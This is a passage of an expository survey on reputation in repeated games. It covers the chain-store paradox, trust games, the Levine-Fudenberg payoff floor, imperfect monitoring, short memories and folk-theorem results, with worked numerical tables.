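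In each round a rival decides whether to challenge the chain, and a round need not be a year. Kreps and Wilson consider a chain that plays *K* times as often for stakes 1/*K* as large. The end phase has the same number of rounds, so it takes 1/*K* as much time. With a prior of 10% and *b* = 0.5, the end phase lasts four years if rivals decide once a year and four months if they decide once a month. In the limit, as *K* grows, the rival stays out until "the very last instant". How much warning outsiders get in calendar time therefore depends on how often the player has to prove itself, which may differ greatly between, say, a shop that sells every day and a government that faces a few large decisions.

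### The same game as a question of trust

The same structure applies when outsiders decide whether to trust someone, which is a more natural example of principled conduct than a price war. Camerer and Weigelt (1988), in *Experimental Tests of a Sequential Equilibrium Reputation Model*, used an eight-round lending game in which a lender lends or refuses, and a borrower who receives a loan repays or reneges. *An experimental study of the repeated trust game with incomplete information* uses a similar game in which one player may be a type that always rewards trust.

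Kreps and Wilson did not work out a trust version, so what follows adapts their argument and is not a result they state. Let the outsiders be short-run players, who each play once but see past play. The payoffs in each round are these:

| What happens | Outsider earns | Player earns |
|---|---|---|
| Outsider refuses | 0 | 0 |
| Outsider trusts, player honours the trust | 1 − *b* | 1 |
| Outsider trusts, player abuses the trust | −*b* | 2 |

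An outsider who expects honourable conduct with probability *h* earns *h* − *b* on average by trusting. The trust threshold, the lowest probability of honourable conduct at which others will trust the player, is therefore *b*. In the last round, only a committed player honours trust, so the last outsider trusts if the player's reputation is at least *b*. The same backward reasoning as before shows that the outsider with *n* rounds left trusts if the reputation is above *b*ⁿ. The strategic player's chance of honouring trust also follows the chain's formula.

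One detail changes. When an outsider is indifferent, it must trust just often enough to keep the previous round's temptation in balance. Honouring trust earns 1 now and a chance *x* of earning 2 next round, and abusing it earns 2 now and nothing later. These are equal when *x* is one half. With *b* = 0.5 and a prior of 10%, the last rounds look like this for a player whom everyone has trusted so far and who has always honoured that trust:

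| Rounds left | Reputation | Reputation needed | Chance that the outsider trusts | Chance that a strategic player honours the trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 or more | 10% | 3.1% or less | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 10% | 6.25% | 100% | 78% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 12.5% | 50% | 43% |
| 2 | 25% | 25% | 50% | 33% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0% |

This matches the pattern Camerer and Weigelt derive for their lending game, where borrowers who would rather renege repay in the early rounds and renege increasingly often later. In the end phase, each honourable act raises the reputation only to the level the next round requires, so from three rounds out the outsiders are at most barely willing to trust.

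The important difference from the chain store is that a player who needs trust cannot raise a reputation that is too low. When rivals doubt a chain, they enter, which gives it a chance to fight and restore their fear. When outsiders doubt a player who needs their trust, they refuse, so the player gets no chance to honour it. The player's reputation stays where it was while the required level doubles every round, so every later outsider refuses too. In a three-round game, a chain with a reputation of 10% would face an entrant at once and could raise its reputation to 25% by fighting, while a player seeking trust with the same 10% would never be trusted at all.

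Committed players also lose trust near the end. In the table, a committed player has a one in two chance of being refused in each of the last three rounds, provided nobody has refused earlier, so only one in eight keeps everyone's trust to the end. Just under half of the strategic players are also refused before they abuse anyone's trust, so an outside observer would never learn that they were strategic.

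If gains and losses shrink in proportion, an outsider who plays only once gains nothing by staking a smaller amount, since the odds are the same. An outsider who will deal with the player again can learn from a small test. Hua and Watson (2022) model such a relationship. In each period, a principal chooses the size of the project, and an agent then cooperates or betrays. Only the agent knows how much it would gain from betrayal.

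### How patient does the player have to be?

So far the chain has valued a point in the last town as highly as a point today. If it instead counts next round's payoff at only a fraction ρ of this round's, Kreps and Wilson find that the thresholds for entry stay the same as long as ρ is above 1/*a*, which is 0.67 with Selten's payoffs. Only the probabilities with which indifferent rivals stay out change. When ρ is between 1/(*a* + 1) and 1/*a*, or 0.4 and 0.67, the chain still deters entry in a long game, but play in the last rounds becomes complicated.

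The effect disappears when ρ is below 0.4. Fighting lowers the chain's payoff by 1 today, and even an endless series of undisturbed towns afterwards would be worth ρ*a*/(1 − ρ), which is less than 1 when ρ is below 1/(*a* + 1). A strategic chain then accepts the first entrant whatever the rivals believe. Since only committed chains fight, rivals enter if the prior is below *b*, and a prior of 10% no longer deters anyone.

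The trust game has a similar limit. If abusing trust earns *g* times as much as honouring it in every round, the strategic player gives up a fraction 1 − 1/*g* of the payoff from abuse by honouring trust. It does so only if it values the next round at that fraction or more of the present one. The limit is 0.5 when *g* = 2 and 0.9 when *g* = 10. Below the limit, the strategic player abuses trust at the first opportunity.

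### Players who differ in how tempted they are

Kreps and Wilson's solution has players randomise, which can look artificial because few managers toss a coin to decide whether to start a price war. Milgrom and Roberts remove the randomising. In their model, every calculating chain loses money from a price war, but the size of the loss varies between chains and rivals cannot see it. Rivals also differ in what they could earn elsewhere. There is a small chance ε that the chain is a mechanical fighter, and another small chance that it always shares the market.

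A chain fights if its loss from a war is below a cutoff. The cutoff falls as fewer markets remain, so a chain that would fight late would also fight early. When a chain fights, rivals can therefore infer that its loss is below the cutoff for that date, and they learn more from a war near the end, when the cutoff is lower. Each chain follows a definite plan, but rivals don't know its losses, so they can only assign a probability to its fighting.

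This version also answers an objection to the choice of committed type. In Kreps and Wilson's model, some chains gain from every price war. Here no calculating chain does, and entrants are instead unsure whether the chain calculates at all. The results are qualitatively the same, and the equilibrium is unique without the extra condition that fighting never lowers a reputation.

The cutoffs depend on how many markets remain and how patient the chain is, but not on how many markets there were at the start. A chain that gives more weight to the future will bear larger losses, so rivals expect more wars and enter less, which makes a war more rewarding. Milgrom and Roberts conclude from this that a reputation is worth more the more often its owner can use it. They suggest that social mobility may weaken people's incentive to build a reputation for honesty, because it reduces how often they deal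 with others who know their record.

Some rivals in this model have such poor alternatives that they enter even when they are sure of a price war. Price wars therefore occur in the early rounds, which never happens in Kreps and Wilson's equilibrium, and the chain can build a visible record. Milgrom and Roberts calculate the maximum number of entrants that a chain that always fights can meet. In their example, the keenest rival enters only if it puts the chance of a war below 25%. The chain then meets at most four entrants if ε is one in a thousand, nine if it is one in a million, and 14 if it is one in a billion. As in the chain-store formula, the maximum grows with the logarithm of 1/ε and does not depend on the number of markets.

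Milgrom and Roberts describe possible real-world cases. Government studies in the United States and Britain found that some shipping companies used "fighting ships" to undercut new competitors, and IBM appears to have worried that a mild response to the makers of compatible equipment would attract more of them. Milgrom and Roberts admit that it is hard to tell whether any of the shipping companies cut prices to frighten off later entrants. A company that only wanted to destroy its current rival would behave the same way, so cases like these are weak evidence for the model.

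### Rosenthal's simpler idea

A year before these articles, Rosenthal had suggested that doubt about other people's moves could sustain cooperation without different types of player. A player should estimate how likely each later move is, as one would estimate the weather, and reason backwards from those estimates. In his example, two players take turns either ending the game or passing, and the larger the difference in payoff between the two moves, the more likely a player is to pick the better one. The last player passes with probability 10%, although passing is a mistake. This slightly reduces what the previous player expects to lose by passing, so that player passes with probability 22%. The probability is about 36% one move earlier and reaches 100% further back.

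In the chain-store game, a small doubt about whether the chain will accept the last rival makes entering the last town slightly less attractive. Fighting the second-last rival then costs the chain a little less, so that rival has more doubt about being accepted, and the doubt keeps growing back through the earlier towns. Rosenthal expected rivals to stay out for much of the game, but he did not do the calculation.

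Kreps and Wilson credit Rosenthal with first tracing the chain-store paradox to unrealistic assumptions about what the players know. In his approach, players are uncertain about future moves, and rivals don't need to learn anything from what the chain has already done. In the reputation models, past conduct matters because it is evidence of a player's type. Kreps and Wilson object that Rosenthal's method needs arbitrary guesses about how people will behave, but concede that their own needs arbitrary assumptions about what people know.

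### When both sides have a reputation to protect

The calm before the end phase depends on rivals having no reputation of their own to build. Kreps and Wilson also study a chain that faces the same rival in every round, with each side unsure how tough the other is. The rival may be a tough type that profits from entering even during a price war. This gives an ordinary rival a reason to enter and keep fighting, in the hope that the chain will give way. Each side pretends to be tougher than it is, and the fight can start in the first round.

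The result is a war of attrition, a contest in which each side takes losses to stay in and wins if the other gives up first. Kreps and Wilson solve it for continuous time. With Selten's payoffs counted per year, an ordinary chain loses 1 a year and an ordinary rival loses 0.5 while both stay in. If one side gives up with *t* years left, the other earns 1.5*t* if it is the chain and 0.5*t* if it is the rival.

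Neither ordinary player can be certain to fight on or to quit, so each must be indifferent between the two. With ten years left, the chain wins 15 if the rival gives up and loses 1 for each year it fights, so it is indifferent when the rival gives up at a rate of 1/15, or about 7%, a year. The rival's prize is 5 and its loss is 0.5 a year, so the chain must give up at a rate of 10% a year. With two years left, the prizes are smaller, and the rates rise to 33% a year for the rival and 50% for the chain. The longer both hold out, the more convinced each becomes that the other is tough.

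Suppose a chain and its rival each start a ten-year contest with a 10% chance of being tough, which is their reputation. Equal reputations favour the chain because it has more to win relative to its costs, and the rival would need a reputation of about 22% to match it. An ordinary rival therefore gives up immediately about 60% of the time. If the rival enters, its reputation rises to 22% and the war begins. By the time one year remains, every ordinary player has given up, so any war still going on is between two tough ones. At the outset, an ordinary chain expects to earn about 8 points, compared with 15 if it knew the rival was ordinary.

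Milgrom and Roberts think this model closely resembles one real contest in several respects. When Procter & Gamble brought its Folger's coffee to the eastern United States, it fought fierce price wars with Maxwell House, and Milgrom and Roberts suggest these may have been central to Procter & Gamble's decision to stay out of New York City.

The war of attrition needs two players who both expect to keep playing. Kreps and Wilson also consider a chain that meets a series of rivals who are all of the same unknown type but each play only once. The first rival then has almost nothing to gain by pretending to be tough, because it won't play again, and if it is ordinary it nearly always stays out.

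## What does a good reputation guarantee a patient player?

Kreps and Wilson's solution gives the probability of every move, but only for the chain-store game. Pei's *Lecture 1* (2023) lists the conditions the 1982 results depend on: a known last round, particular payoffs, rivals who see everything the chain has done, and the strict standard of sequential equilibrium. Applying the results to a central bank or a restaurant would mean solving a new game each time.

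In *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*, Levine and Fudenberg (1989) looked for a floor, the least that a patient player can earn if others think there is some chance that the player is principled. This let them avoid working out how everyone would play.

### The action a player would most like to be bound to

Pei illustrates the theorem with a firm that sells to a long series of customers, each of whom buys once. In every round, the firm chooses high or low effort, and the customer simultaneously decides whether to trust it. Later customers can see the firm's effort, even in rounds when the customer didn't trust it.

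| | Customer trusts | Customer does not trust |
|---|---|---|
| **High effort** | 2, 1 | −1, 0 |
| **Low effort** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

Low effort always earns the firm one point more than high effort, so in a single round the firm chooses low effort. The customer expects this and doesn't trust the firm, so both earn 0. If the firm could publicly commit to high effort, every customer would trust it and it would earn 2. Game theorists call high effort the firm's Stackelberg action and 2 its Stackelberg payoff. A customer gains a point by trusting a firm that works hard and loses a point by trusting one that doesn't, so the trust threshold is a 50% chance of high effort.

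The theorem concerns one long-run player who faces an endless series of short-run players. The short-run players assign a positive probability to the long-run player being committed to the Stackelberg action. In every Nash equilibrium, a strategic long-run player then has a guaranteed minimum payoff, which approaches the Stackelberg payoff as the player becomes more patient.

If customers were sure that the firm was strategic, a patient firm could end up with any average payoff between 0 and 2. If they have a small doubt, only the top of that range remains possible. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 9* of a course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, contrasts this with the folk theorem, under which almost anything can happen when players are patient. In the reputation model, more patience makes the prediction more precise.

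### Counting the rounds of doubt

The proof starts from what a strategic firm would earn if it copied the committed type in every round. Since the firm could always do this, its equilibrium payoff must be at least as high, even if it does something else.

If a customer thinks high effort is at least 50% likely, they trust the firm, and the firm earns 2. Otherwise, the firm may lose the sale, but it works hard anyway, and everyone sees that it did. By Bayes' rule, its reputation then rises from *p* to *p*/*h*, where *h* is the probability the customer gave to high effort. Since *h* was below 50%, the reputation more than doubles. In the other rounds it cannot fall, because the firm has done what a committed firm would do.

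A reputation cannot exceed 100%, so it can double only a few times. Starting from 1%, six rounds of doubt take it above 64%. A seventh would take it above 128%, which is impossible, so there can be at most six. In general, a prior of δ and a trust threshold of *b* allow at most

ln δ / ln *b*

rounds of doubt. For a prior of 0.01 and a threshold of 0.5 this is 6.6, which again means six. Kreps and Wilson limited the number of entrants with almost the same count. In their game the doubts come at the end, whereas here they can come at any time and there need be no last round.

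This argument assumes much less about the players than backward induction does. According to Wolitzky, outsiders need only respond sensibly to some plan the strategic player might follow, and the player need only respond sensibly to such outsiders.

As in the pooling phase of the earlier models, customers only have to expect the firm to work hard, not believe that it is principled. A strategic firm can rarely convince them that it is principled, because under Bayes' rule its expected future reputation equals its current one. If customers initially see a 1% chance that the firm is principled, the chance that its reputation ever reaches 50% is at most 2%.

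Expecting good conduct is enough for outsiders who care only about conduct. If they also care about a hidden quality, good conduct may not reveal it, and the player may earn less than the floor. The guarantee still holds in Wolitzky's example of diners who want a talented and hard-working cook, because hard work also convinces them that the cook is talented.

### How much the floor is worth

Early rounds count most for an impatient player, so the worst case is that all the rounds of doubt come first. Suppose the player values next round's payoff at a fraction ρ of this round's. If there are *k* rounds of doubt, the player's average payoff is at least

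(1 − ρᵏ) × worst payoff + ρᵏ × Stackelberg payoff.

The table shows this floor as a share of the Stackelberg payoff when the worst payoff is 0.

| Prior | Trust threshold | Most rounds of doubt | Floor if ρ = 0.99 | ρ = 0.9 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 3 | 97% | 73% | 12.5% |
| 1% | 50% | 6 | 94% | 53% | 1.6% |
| 0.1% | 50% | 9 | 91% | 39% | 0.2% |
| 1% | 80% | 20 | 82% | 12% | almost 0 |

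Pei's version of the formula rounds 6.6 up to seven, which gives slightly lower floors, such as 48% instead of 53%.

A very patient player loses little from a low prior. At ρ = 0.99, even a prior of one in a million guarantees 83% of the Stackelberg payoff. But no prior in the table guarantees much to a player with ρ = 0.5. The guarantee is even weaker for the firm in Pei's example, because it loses a point whenever it works hard for a customer who doesn't trust it. With a prior of 1%, its guaranteed payoff is at least 1.82 at ρ = 0.99, 0.59 at ρ = 0.9 and −0.95 at ρ = 0.5. The last bound is uninformative, since the firm can always earn at least 0 by shirking.

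Besides patience, ρ can represent the chance that the relationship survives each round. A player then expects 100 rounds if ρ = 0.99, 10 if ρ = 0.9, and two if ρ = 0.5. At ρ = 0.5, the player has almost no guaranteed reward for good conduct, even if they care about the future as much as the present.

Pei says that the results also apply to long but finite games, and the counting argument shows why, since it doesn't require the game to go on forever. Suppose every round counts equally, the worst payoff is 0 and there can be at most six rounds of doubt. The player is then guaranteed at least 94% of the Stackelberg payoff over 100 rounds, 70% over 20 rounds and 40% over 10, but has no guarantee over six rounds or fewer.

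The floor also applies to the whole game, measured from the first round. A player who has behaved well for 94 of 100 rounds may still have a reputation of 1%, if both types would have behaved well in those rounds. All six rounds of doubt may still lie ahead. The theorem therefore gives a player near the end of a game no more protection than a player starting a short game with the same reputation.

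### When refusal leaves nothing to observe

In Pei's model, customers learn about the firm's effort even when they don't trust the firm. Levine and Fudenberg warn that the theorem needs modifying when the two sides don't move at the same time, because outsiders may then be unable to tell the player's strategies apart.

The trust game in the previous section has this problem, since an outsider who refuses leaves no conduct to observe. Suppose the player's reputation is 1% and a strategic player plans to abuse any trust it receives. Every outsider expects a 1% chance of honourable conduct, far below the 50% threshold, and refuses. The player never gets to act, so its plan to abuse trust doesn't lower its payoff. Neither side gains by changing its plan, so this is a Nash equilibrium. The player gets 0 in every round, however patient it is, although its Stackelberg payoff is 1.

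The theorem therefore guarantees more to players who can prove doubters wrong, such as the chain store or Pei's firm, than to players who first need outsiders' permission to act.

Concern for reputation can even be harmful when customers can refuse to deal with a player. In a game devised by Jeffrey Ely and Juuso Välimäki, a dishonest mechanic always recommends a new engine. An honest mechanic then avoids recommending one even when the car needs it, for fear of looking dishonest. Motorists foresee this and stay away, so everyone loses. *Essays on reputation and repeated games*, a dissertation, finds that the same thing happens when motorists see only a mechanic's recent history, provided that history is long and the mechanic is patient.

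### Conduct seen through noise

Outsiders often see only the results of someone's conduct, which depend partly on luck. A product can fail even if its maker was careful. *Maintaining a Reputation when Strategies are Imperfectly Observed* (Fudenberg and Levine, 1992) extends the theorem to this case and gives lower and upper limits on what the long-run player can earn. If outcomes statistically reveal the player's strategy, then for almost all payoffs both limits approach the Stackelberg payoff as the player becomes more patient.

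Counting is harder here because bad luck can damage the reputation of a player who behaves perfectly. That reputation still tends to rise over time if the player always acts as the committed type would. With high probability, outsiders' predictions are then far from the truth in only a limited number of rounds, and this number does not depend on the player's patience. Wolitzky describes a later proof by Olivier Gossner that puts a limit on the outsiders' total expected prediction error.

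Suppose high effort produces a good result 90% of the time and low effort 50% of the time. A customer who thinks high effort is 50% likely expects a good result with probability 70%. A good result then multiplies the firm's reputation by 0.9/0.7, or about 1.3, whereas seeing high effort directly would double it. A bad result cuts it to a third of its previous value. For a firm that always works hard and starts with a reputation of 1%, Gossner's method gives an average of at most about 40 rounds of doubt, compared with six if customers could see effort directly. At ρ = 0.99, this lowers the floor from 94% of the Stackelberg payoff to about 67%. A patient enough player still gets close to 100%, but it must be much more patient.

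If outsiders can't tell two kinds of conduct apart by their results, they may keep responding to the wrong one. The floor on the player's payoff therefore assumes the worst response they might make to any conduct that looks nearly the same as the player's own.

The 1992 theorem also covers players committed to randomising. Pei's firm would earn more by committing to work hard just over half the time than by always working hard. Customers would still be willing to trust it, and it would earn an average of nearly 2.5. Outsiders see only the firm's good and bad rounds, not the probability behind them, so the same proof applies. If they think there is some chance that the firm is committed to this policy, a very patient firm is guaranteed nearly 2.5. The best reputation may therefore be for working hard just often enough to keep customers' trust.

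### High earnings without good conduct

The theorem limits what the player earns but does not require a strategic player to behave well. Li and Pei (2021) show in *Equilibrium Behaviors in Repeated Games* that when there is no last round and outsiders see everything, a patient player can take the Stackelberg action anywhere from a certain minimum frequency up to 100% of the time, depending on the equilibrium.

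The minimum comes from two conditions. Outsiders must be willing to respond as they do, given what they expect, and the player must earn at least the Stackelberg payoff, which it could get by copying the committed type. In Pei's example the firm can meet both conditions in the following way:

- In 80% of rounds, customers trust the firm and it works hard half the time, which earns it an average of 2.5.
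- In the other 20%, it shirks, nobody trusts it, and it earns 0.

The firm earns an overall average of 0.8 × 2.5 = 2, the full Stackelberg payoff, although it works hard in only 40% of rounds. The customers earn an average of 0, the same as if they had never trusted it. If the firm always worked hard, they would earn 1 each.

A single lapse shows that the firm is strategic, so this pattern requires customers to keep dealing with a firm they know is strategic. They can do so because the game has no last round, and future trade gives the firm a reason to work hard often enough. With a known last round, a firm that revealed it was strategic would lose all trust for the rest of the game, as in the tit-for-tat model, so the lapses that Li and Pei allow depend on the relationship being open-ended. Pei's lecture leaves open whether a long finite horizon would give sharper predictions about behaviour.

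Li and Pei also consider how a government could raise the minimum frequency of high effort. It could tax the product that customers buy only from a firm they trust, or subsidise the safer alternative. Customers would then demand a higher chance of high effort before trusting the firm. If this raised the threshold in Pei's example from 50% to 80%, the minimum would rise from 40% to 73%. But at a prior of 1%, the firm could face up to 20 rounds of doubt instead of six, so a less patient firm would have less reason to seek trust. Li and Pei find a similar trade-off in the chain-store game, where a small subsidy for entrants makes the chain fight more often but a large one removes its reason to fight.

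### Reputations that run out

*Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations* (Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson, 2004) studies a strategic player whose conduct outsiders see only through noisy signals. Any signal can follow any action, but over time the signals reveal which action the player is taking. As Wolitzky states their theorem, in every Nash equilibrium outsiders eventually become certain that this player is not committed to conduct that differs from what self-interest would dictate in a single round.

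When a player has behaved well for so long that outsiders would blame a bad result on luck, a lapse barely harms the player's reputation, so the player sometimes lapses. These lapses may be rare, but they never stop, and over time outsiders learn from the results what kind of player they face.

This doesn't contradict the payoff floor, because the floor depends mostly on the early rounds. For a player with ρ = 0.99, the first 100 rounds carry 63% of the weight in the average payoff, and everything after round 459 carries only 1%. The collapse of a reputation in round 1,000 barely affects the player's average payoff, although it matters a great deal to the outsiders who arrive then. Li and Pei add that the theorem does not show how quickly a reputation fades.

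Real reputations do seem to last, and Wolitzky describes two explanations. One is that the player's type sometimes changes, for instance when a firm gets new managers. If there is a small chance each round that the type is drawn again with the original odds, outsiders can never be sure they face a strategic player. The payoff floor then holds at every later date too, but it is the floor for a lower starting reputation, equal to the prior times the chance of a new draw. If both are 1%, that starting reputation is one in 10,000, and there can be 13 rounds of doubt instead of six.

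The other explanation is that outsiders forget. In a model by Qingmin Liu and Andrzej Skrzypacz, outsiders see only the recent past and trust the player a little more with each round since the last betrayal. The strategic player waits until the visible record is clean, then betrays them again, and the cycle restarts.

### Short memories

Whether forgetting helps or harms outsiders depends on how their trust affects a player's gain from betrayal. In Liu and Skrzypacz's model, the player gains more from betrayal when outsiders trust more. *Reputation Effects under Short Memories* (Pei, 2023) assumes the opposite. In its main example, shirking saves a seller less when customers trust the seller.

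Each customer sees how often the seller shirked in the last few rounds, but not in which rounds, and does not know how long the game has been going on. Pei compares this to eBay, which showed how many positive and negative ratings a seller had received in the past six months, but not exactly when. He proves that a patient seller can secure at least the payoff from always working hard, even if customers see only the last round.

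The proof shows that a seller never runs down a good record and later rebuilds it. Rebuilding means working hard while customers are suspicious, when effort is most costly. If that were worthwhile, so would be continuing to work hard while customers still trusted the seller. A seller therefore shirks while its record is clean at most once in the whole game. A customer who sees a clean record and doesn't know the date thinks the seller is very unlikely to be shirking now, and so trusts it.

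Longer memories can make customers worse off. Suppose they can see the last 20 rounds and the seller shirks in one round out of every 20. Each customer sees one lapse and knows that the seller is strategic, but still trusts it because the chance that it will shirk now is only about 5%. No customer has a reason to punish the seller, so it keeps shirking. If customers could see only the last two rounds and the seller shirked every other round, they would expect a 50% chance of a lapse, which is much harder to ignore. Pei shows that customers are guaranteed nearly the best possible outcome in every equilibrium only if their memory is shorter than a certain cutoff.

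### Commitments that a player chooses

All these models assume that a committed type exists and does not choose its rule of conduct. Milgrom and Roberts had suggested that a chain might be committed because it had bound itself in advance. *Reputation and Imperfectly Observable Commitment* (Adolph and Wolfstetter, 1996) tests this idea in the chain-store game. With a small probability, the chain can bind itself to a plan for every town. It chooses the most profitable plan, which rivals observe with a small chance of error.

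Reputation then has no effect. Rivals enter in every town and the chain never fights, just as in Selten's original game. Suppose the bound chain's plan did include fights. After the town with the last planned fight, every rival will enter anyway, so a chain that isn't bound accepts entry in that town. In earlier towns it copies the bound chain, so rivals have learned nothing about which kind they face. The rival in that town therefore still thinks the chain is probably not bound, and enters. The bound chain would have done better to plan on accepting this rival, so the best plan includes no fights.

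If the chain announced a tougher plan than rivals expected, they would put the difference down to the small error, so the chain could not gain by changing its plan.

Adolph and Wolfstetter acknowledge that their result is limited because they do not let the chain bind itself to a random plan, and in a related game one equilibrium with random plans keeps the value of commitment. Their result also assumes that the chain binds itself only for profit, so it does not apply to someone who would keep a promise at a loss. The result therefore suggests that the 1982 models depend on the possibility of such a person, and that contracts people sign for their own advantage may not be a substitute.

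### When a lapse of trust can end the game

The floor also holds only if the player can survive the rounds of doubt. Luo's *Reputation in the Shadow of Exit* (2024) studies games in which the players' moves affect the chance that the game ends for good. For example, a successful entrant might drive a chain out of business, or an uprising might topple a government. If each round of doubt had a 30% chance of ending the game, a player would have only a 12% chance of surviving six. Patience doesn't help, because a player who is forced out has no later rounds in which to benefit from the reputation.

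Luo finds two conditions that together restore the Stackelberg payoff. The game must be likely enough to continue that the player gains by copying the committed type. Outsiders must also act the same way whenever they hold the same belief about the player. Without the second condition, even an extremely patient player earns almost nothing in some equilibria, because outsiders can treat the player differently for reasons unrelated to its reputation.

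Luo applies this to governments that face a possible revolt in every period and can choose how harshly to punish it. A government whose average strength is above a certain level gets its Stackelberg payoff, while one below that level almost certainly falls in the first period, before it has time to build a reputation. Two governments that look nearly the same at the start can therefore have very different fates.

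## Does it matter what kind of principle people imagine?

In each model so far, cooperation depends on a small chance that a player follows a particular rule, such as tit-for-tat or always fighting entrants. Kreps and colleagues showed in their 1982 article that a different rule can give a very different result. Their second model replaces the tit-for-tat player with someone who enjoys mutual cooperation.

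### A player who enjoys cooperating

Suppose such a player has the usual payoffs, except that defecting against a cooperator earns 0.5 instead of 1.5. The player then prefers to cooperate with a cooperator and earn 1, but still prefers to defect against a defector, because cooperating alone loses half a point.

If Row may be a player who enjoys cooperating and everyone knows that Column is strategic, nobody cooperates. Column defects in the last round whatever has happened before. Row foresees this and defects too, even if Row does enjoy cooperating, and backward induction extends the result to every earlier round. Kreps and colleagues add that the same happens whenever the doubt concerns only one player's round-by-round payoffs. The argument doesn't apply to tit-for-tat, because a tit-for-tat Row rewards Column's earlier cooperation even in the last round, when Column is sure to defect.

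If each player thinks the other may enjoy cooperating, cooperation becomes possible. Kreps and colleagues describe an equilibrium in which both cooperate until the last few rounds and treat any defection as proof that the defector is strategic. But permanent defection is also an equilibrium. With the payoffs above, a player who enjoys cooperating will do so in the last round only if the other is at least 50% likely to cooperate. Two such players who expect each other to defect will both defect, even if each is certain that the other enjoys cooperating. Cooperation in this model therefore depends on each side expecting it, whereas the tit-for-tat model guarantees it in a long enough game.

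### Three principles in a three-round game

A three-round game shows what a principle has to contain. A lone defector gets 1.5 and a lone cooperator gets −0.5. Column is strategic and believes there is a 40% chance that Row is committed, a high prior because the game is so short. A committed Row may follow one of three rules: always cooperate, play tit-for-tat, or cooperate until somebody defects and then always defect. The table gives Column's expected total payoff for three plans under each rule.

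| Column's plan | Row may always cooperate | Row may play tit-for-tat | Row may punish for ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, cooperate, defect | 0.8 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Defect, cooperate, defect | 1.3 | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| Defect three times | 1.8 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

If Row may be a type that always cooperates, Column still does best by defecting in every round, because that type's later moves don't depend on what Column does now. A strategic Row has no reason to copy the type, since Column will defect anyway, so only a committed Row ever cooperates. Backward induction works as if the type did not exist, however long the game is and even if the prior probability of the type is 99%.

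Under either of the other rules, Column does best to cooperate twice, and a strategic Row cooperates in the first round so that Column trusts Row in the second. If Column defects once early on, a tit-for-tat Row retaliates for one round and then forgives, so Column loses little. A Row who punishes forever never cooperates again, which deters Column more strongly but also means that one mistake ends the relationship.

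Unconditional good conduct works better in the trust game, where outsiders only decide whether to trust and can't exploit an honourable player. A lender, for example, only needs a borrower who repays. A principle has to include retaliation only when the other side is also tempted to cheat.

People may also have several principles in mind at once. *On the Convergence of First-Order Methods in Signaling Games* (2026) contains a version of the chain-store game in which the chain may be strategic or one of three committed types, each with its own way of attacking a competitor. In the numerical example, the chain is strategic with probability 60%, and the other 40% is split equally among the committed types. The strategic chain shares the market a third of the time and otherwise copies the committed types' three threats equally often. Whichever threat the competitor sees, it thinks the chain is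 equally likely to be committed or bluffing.

### Almost any outcome, given the right type

Fudenberg and Maskin proved that the outcome can depend on the kind of principle people imagine. Their theorem covers any outcome that gives every player more, on average, than some Nash equilibrium of the stage game. However small the prior probability of a committed type, there is a type that sustains approximately that outcome in a sequential equilibrium if the game is long enough. This type follows the desired pattern as long as everyone else has done so, and otherwise plays that Nash equilibrium for the rest of the game.

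The pattern need not be fair. Suppose Column cooperates in every round while Row alternates between cooperating and defecting. Row then averages 1.25 points a round and Column 0.25. Let each player have a 5% chance of being a type who sticks to this pattern until someone breaks it and then defects forever. With *n* rounds left, a strategic Column who goes along with the pattern can expect to gain about 0.05 × 0.25 × *n* points from the chance that Row is committed, and loses at most about half a point if Row is not. Breaking the pattern gains at most 1.5. Column therefore goes along while more than about 160 rounds remain. In a game of 10,000 rounds, Row can exploit Column every other round for more than 98% of the game. The same 5% chance could instead sustain equal cooperation, or a pattern in which Column exploits Row.

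In games with two players, Fudenberg and Maskin extend the result to any outcome that gives each player more than their minimax payoff, the lowest payoff the other player can force on them. That payoff can be below the player's payoff in any Nash equilibrium of the stage game, and sustaining these outcomes takes a more elaborate committed type. Strategic players would not carry out a costly punishment close to the end, so the committed type keeps a record of late offences and punishes them in a final phase. The length of that phase does not depend on the length of the game, so it is a negligible part of a long game.

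The theorem threatened this approach, because if theorists can explain any outcome by picking the right type, their models predict very little. Schmidt (1992), in *Reputation and Equilibrium Characterization in Repeated Games with Conflicting Interests*, recalls that economists in the early 1980s used such models to solve all kinds of puzzles, and that this result considerably dampened their enthusiasm. Fudenberg and Maskin's partial answer was that one can argue for or against an equilibrium by asking whether the type behind it is believable. A borrower who always repays is more believable than a Column who accepts being exploited in alternate rounds but would punish any other pattern forever.

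Schmidt also objects that Fudenberg and Maskin's theorem allows only one very specific type for each outcome, while people who are unsure about an opponent would presumably consider many possibilities. Levine and Fudenberg's payoff floor, from the previous section, holds whatever other types outsiders have in mind, as long as the Stackelberg type is among them. Schmidt shows that in some games the folk theorem's equilibria are not robust in this way. In a game of fixed length, they survive the addition of other types if those types are rare enough. But if one of those types is committed to the Stackelberg action, it comes to dominate play as the game gets longer.

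### Opponents who also look ahead

Levine and Fudenberg's floor on the player's payoff applies only if opponents care just about the current round. Opponents who expect to meet the player again may respond badly today to test the player, or because they fear what will happen if they don't.

Schmidt shows that the floor still holds in games of "conflicting interests", where the Stackelberg action keeps the opponent down to the minimax payoff. In the chain-store game, for example, the chain would like to commit to fighting, and a rival facing that commitment can do no better than stay out. A far-sighted rival that enters anyway takes a loss today, so it must expect the chain to give way fairly soon. Each time the chain fights instead, its reputation rises, so the counting argument from the previous section limits how often this can happen. The limit grows with the rival's patience, so the chain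 must be sufficiently more patient than the rival. If each side would gain by holding the other down, the more patient one prevails.

Outside this class, the floor can fail no matter how patient the player is. In Schmidt's example, Row and Column each earn 10 if they coordinate on the better of two options. Row is strategic with probability 80% and committed to the better option with probability 10%. With the remaining 10% probability, Row takes the better option until either player departs from the expected pattern, then switches to the worse one forever. In equilibrium, Row takes the better option in every round, but Column deliberately fails to match it once every 20 rounds, so Row averages 9.5 instead of 10.

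Column would like to match Row every time, but doing so might provoke the vindictive type. A 90% chance of gaining half a point per round does not make up for a 10% chance of losing almost everything. A strategic Row can't reassure Column, because all three types behave identically on the expected path. Row could stand out only by taking the worse option, which a committed Row would never do.

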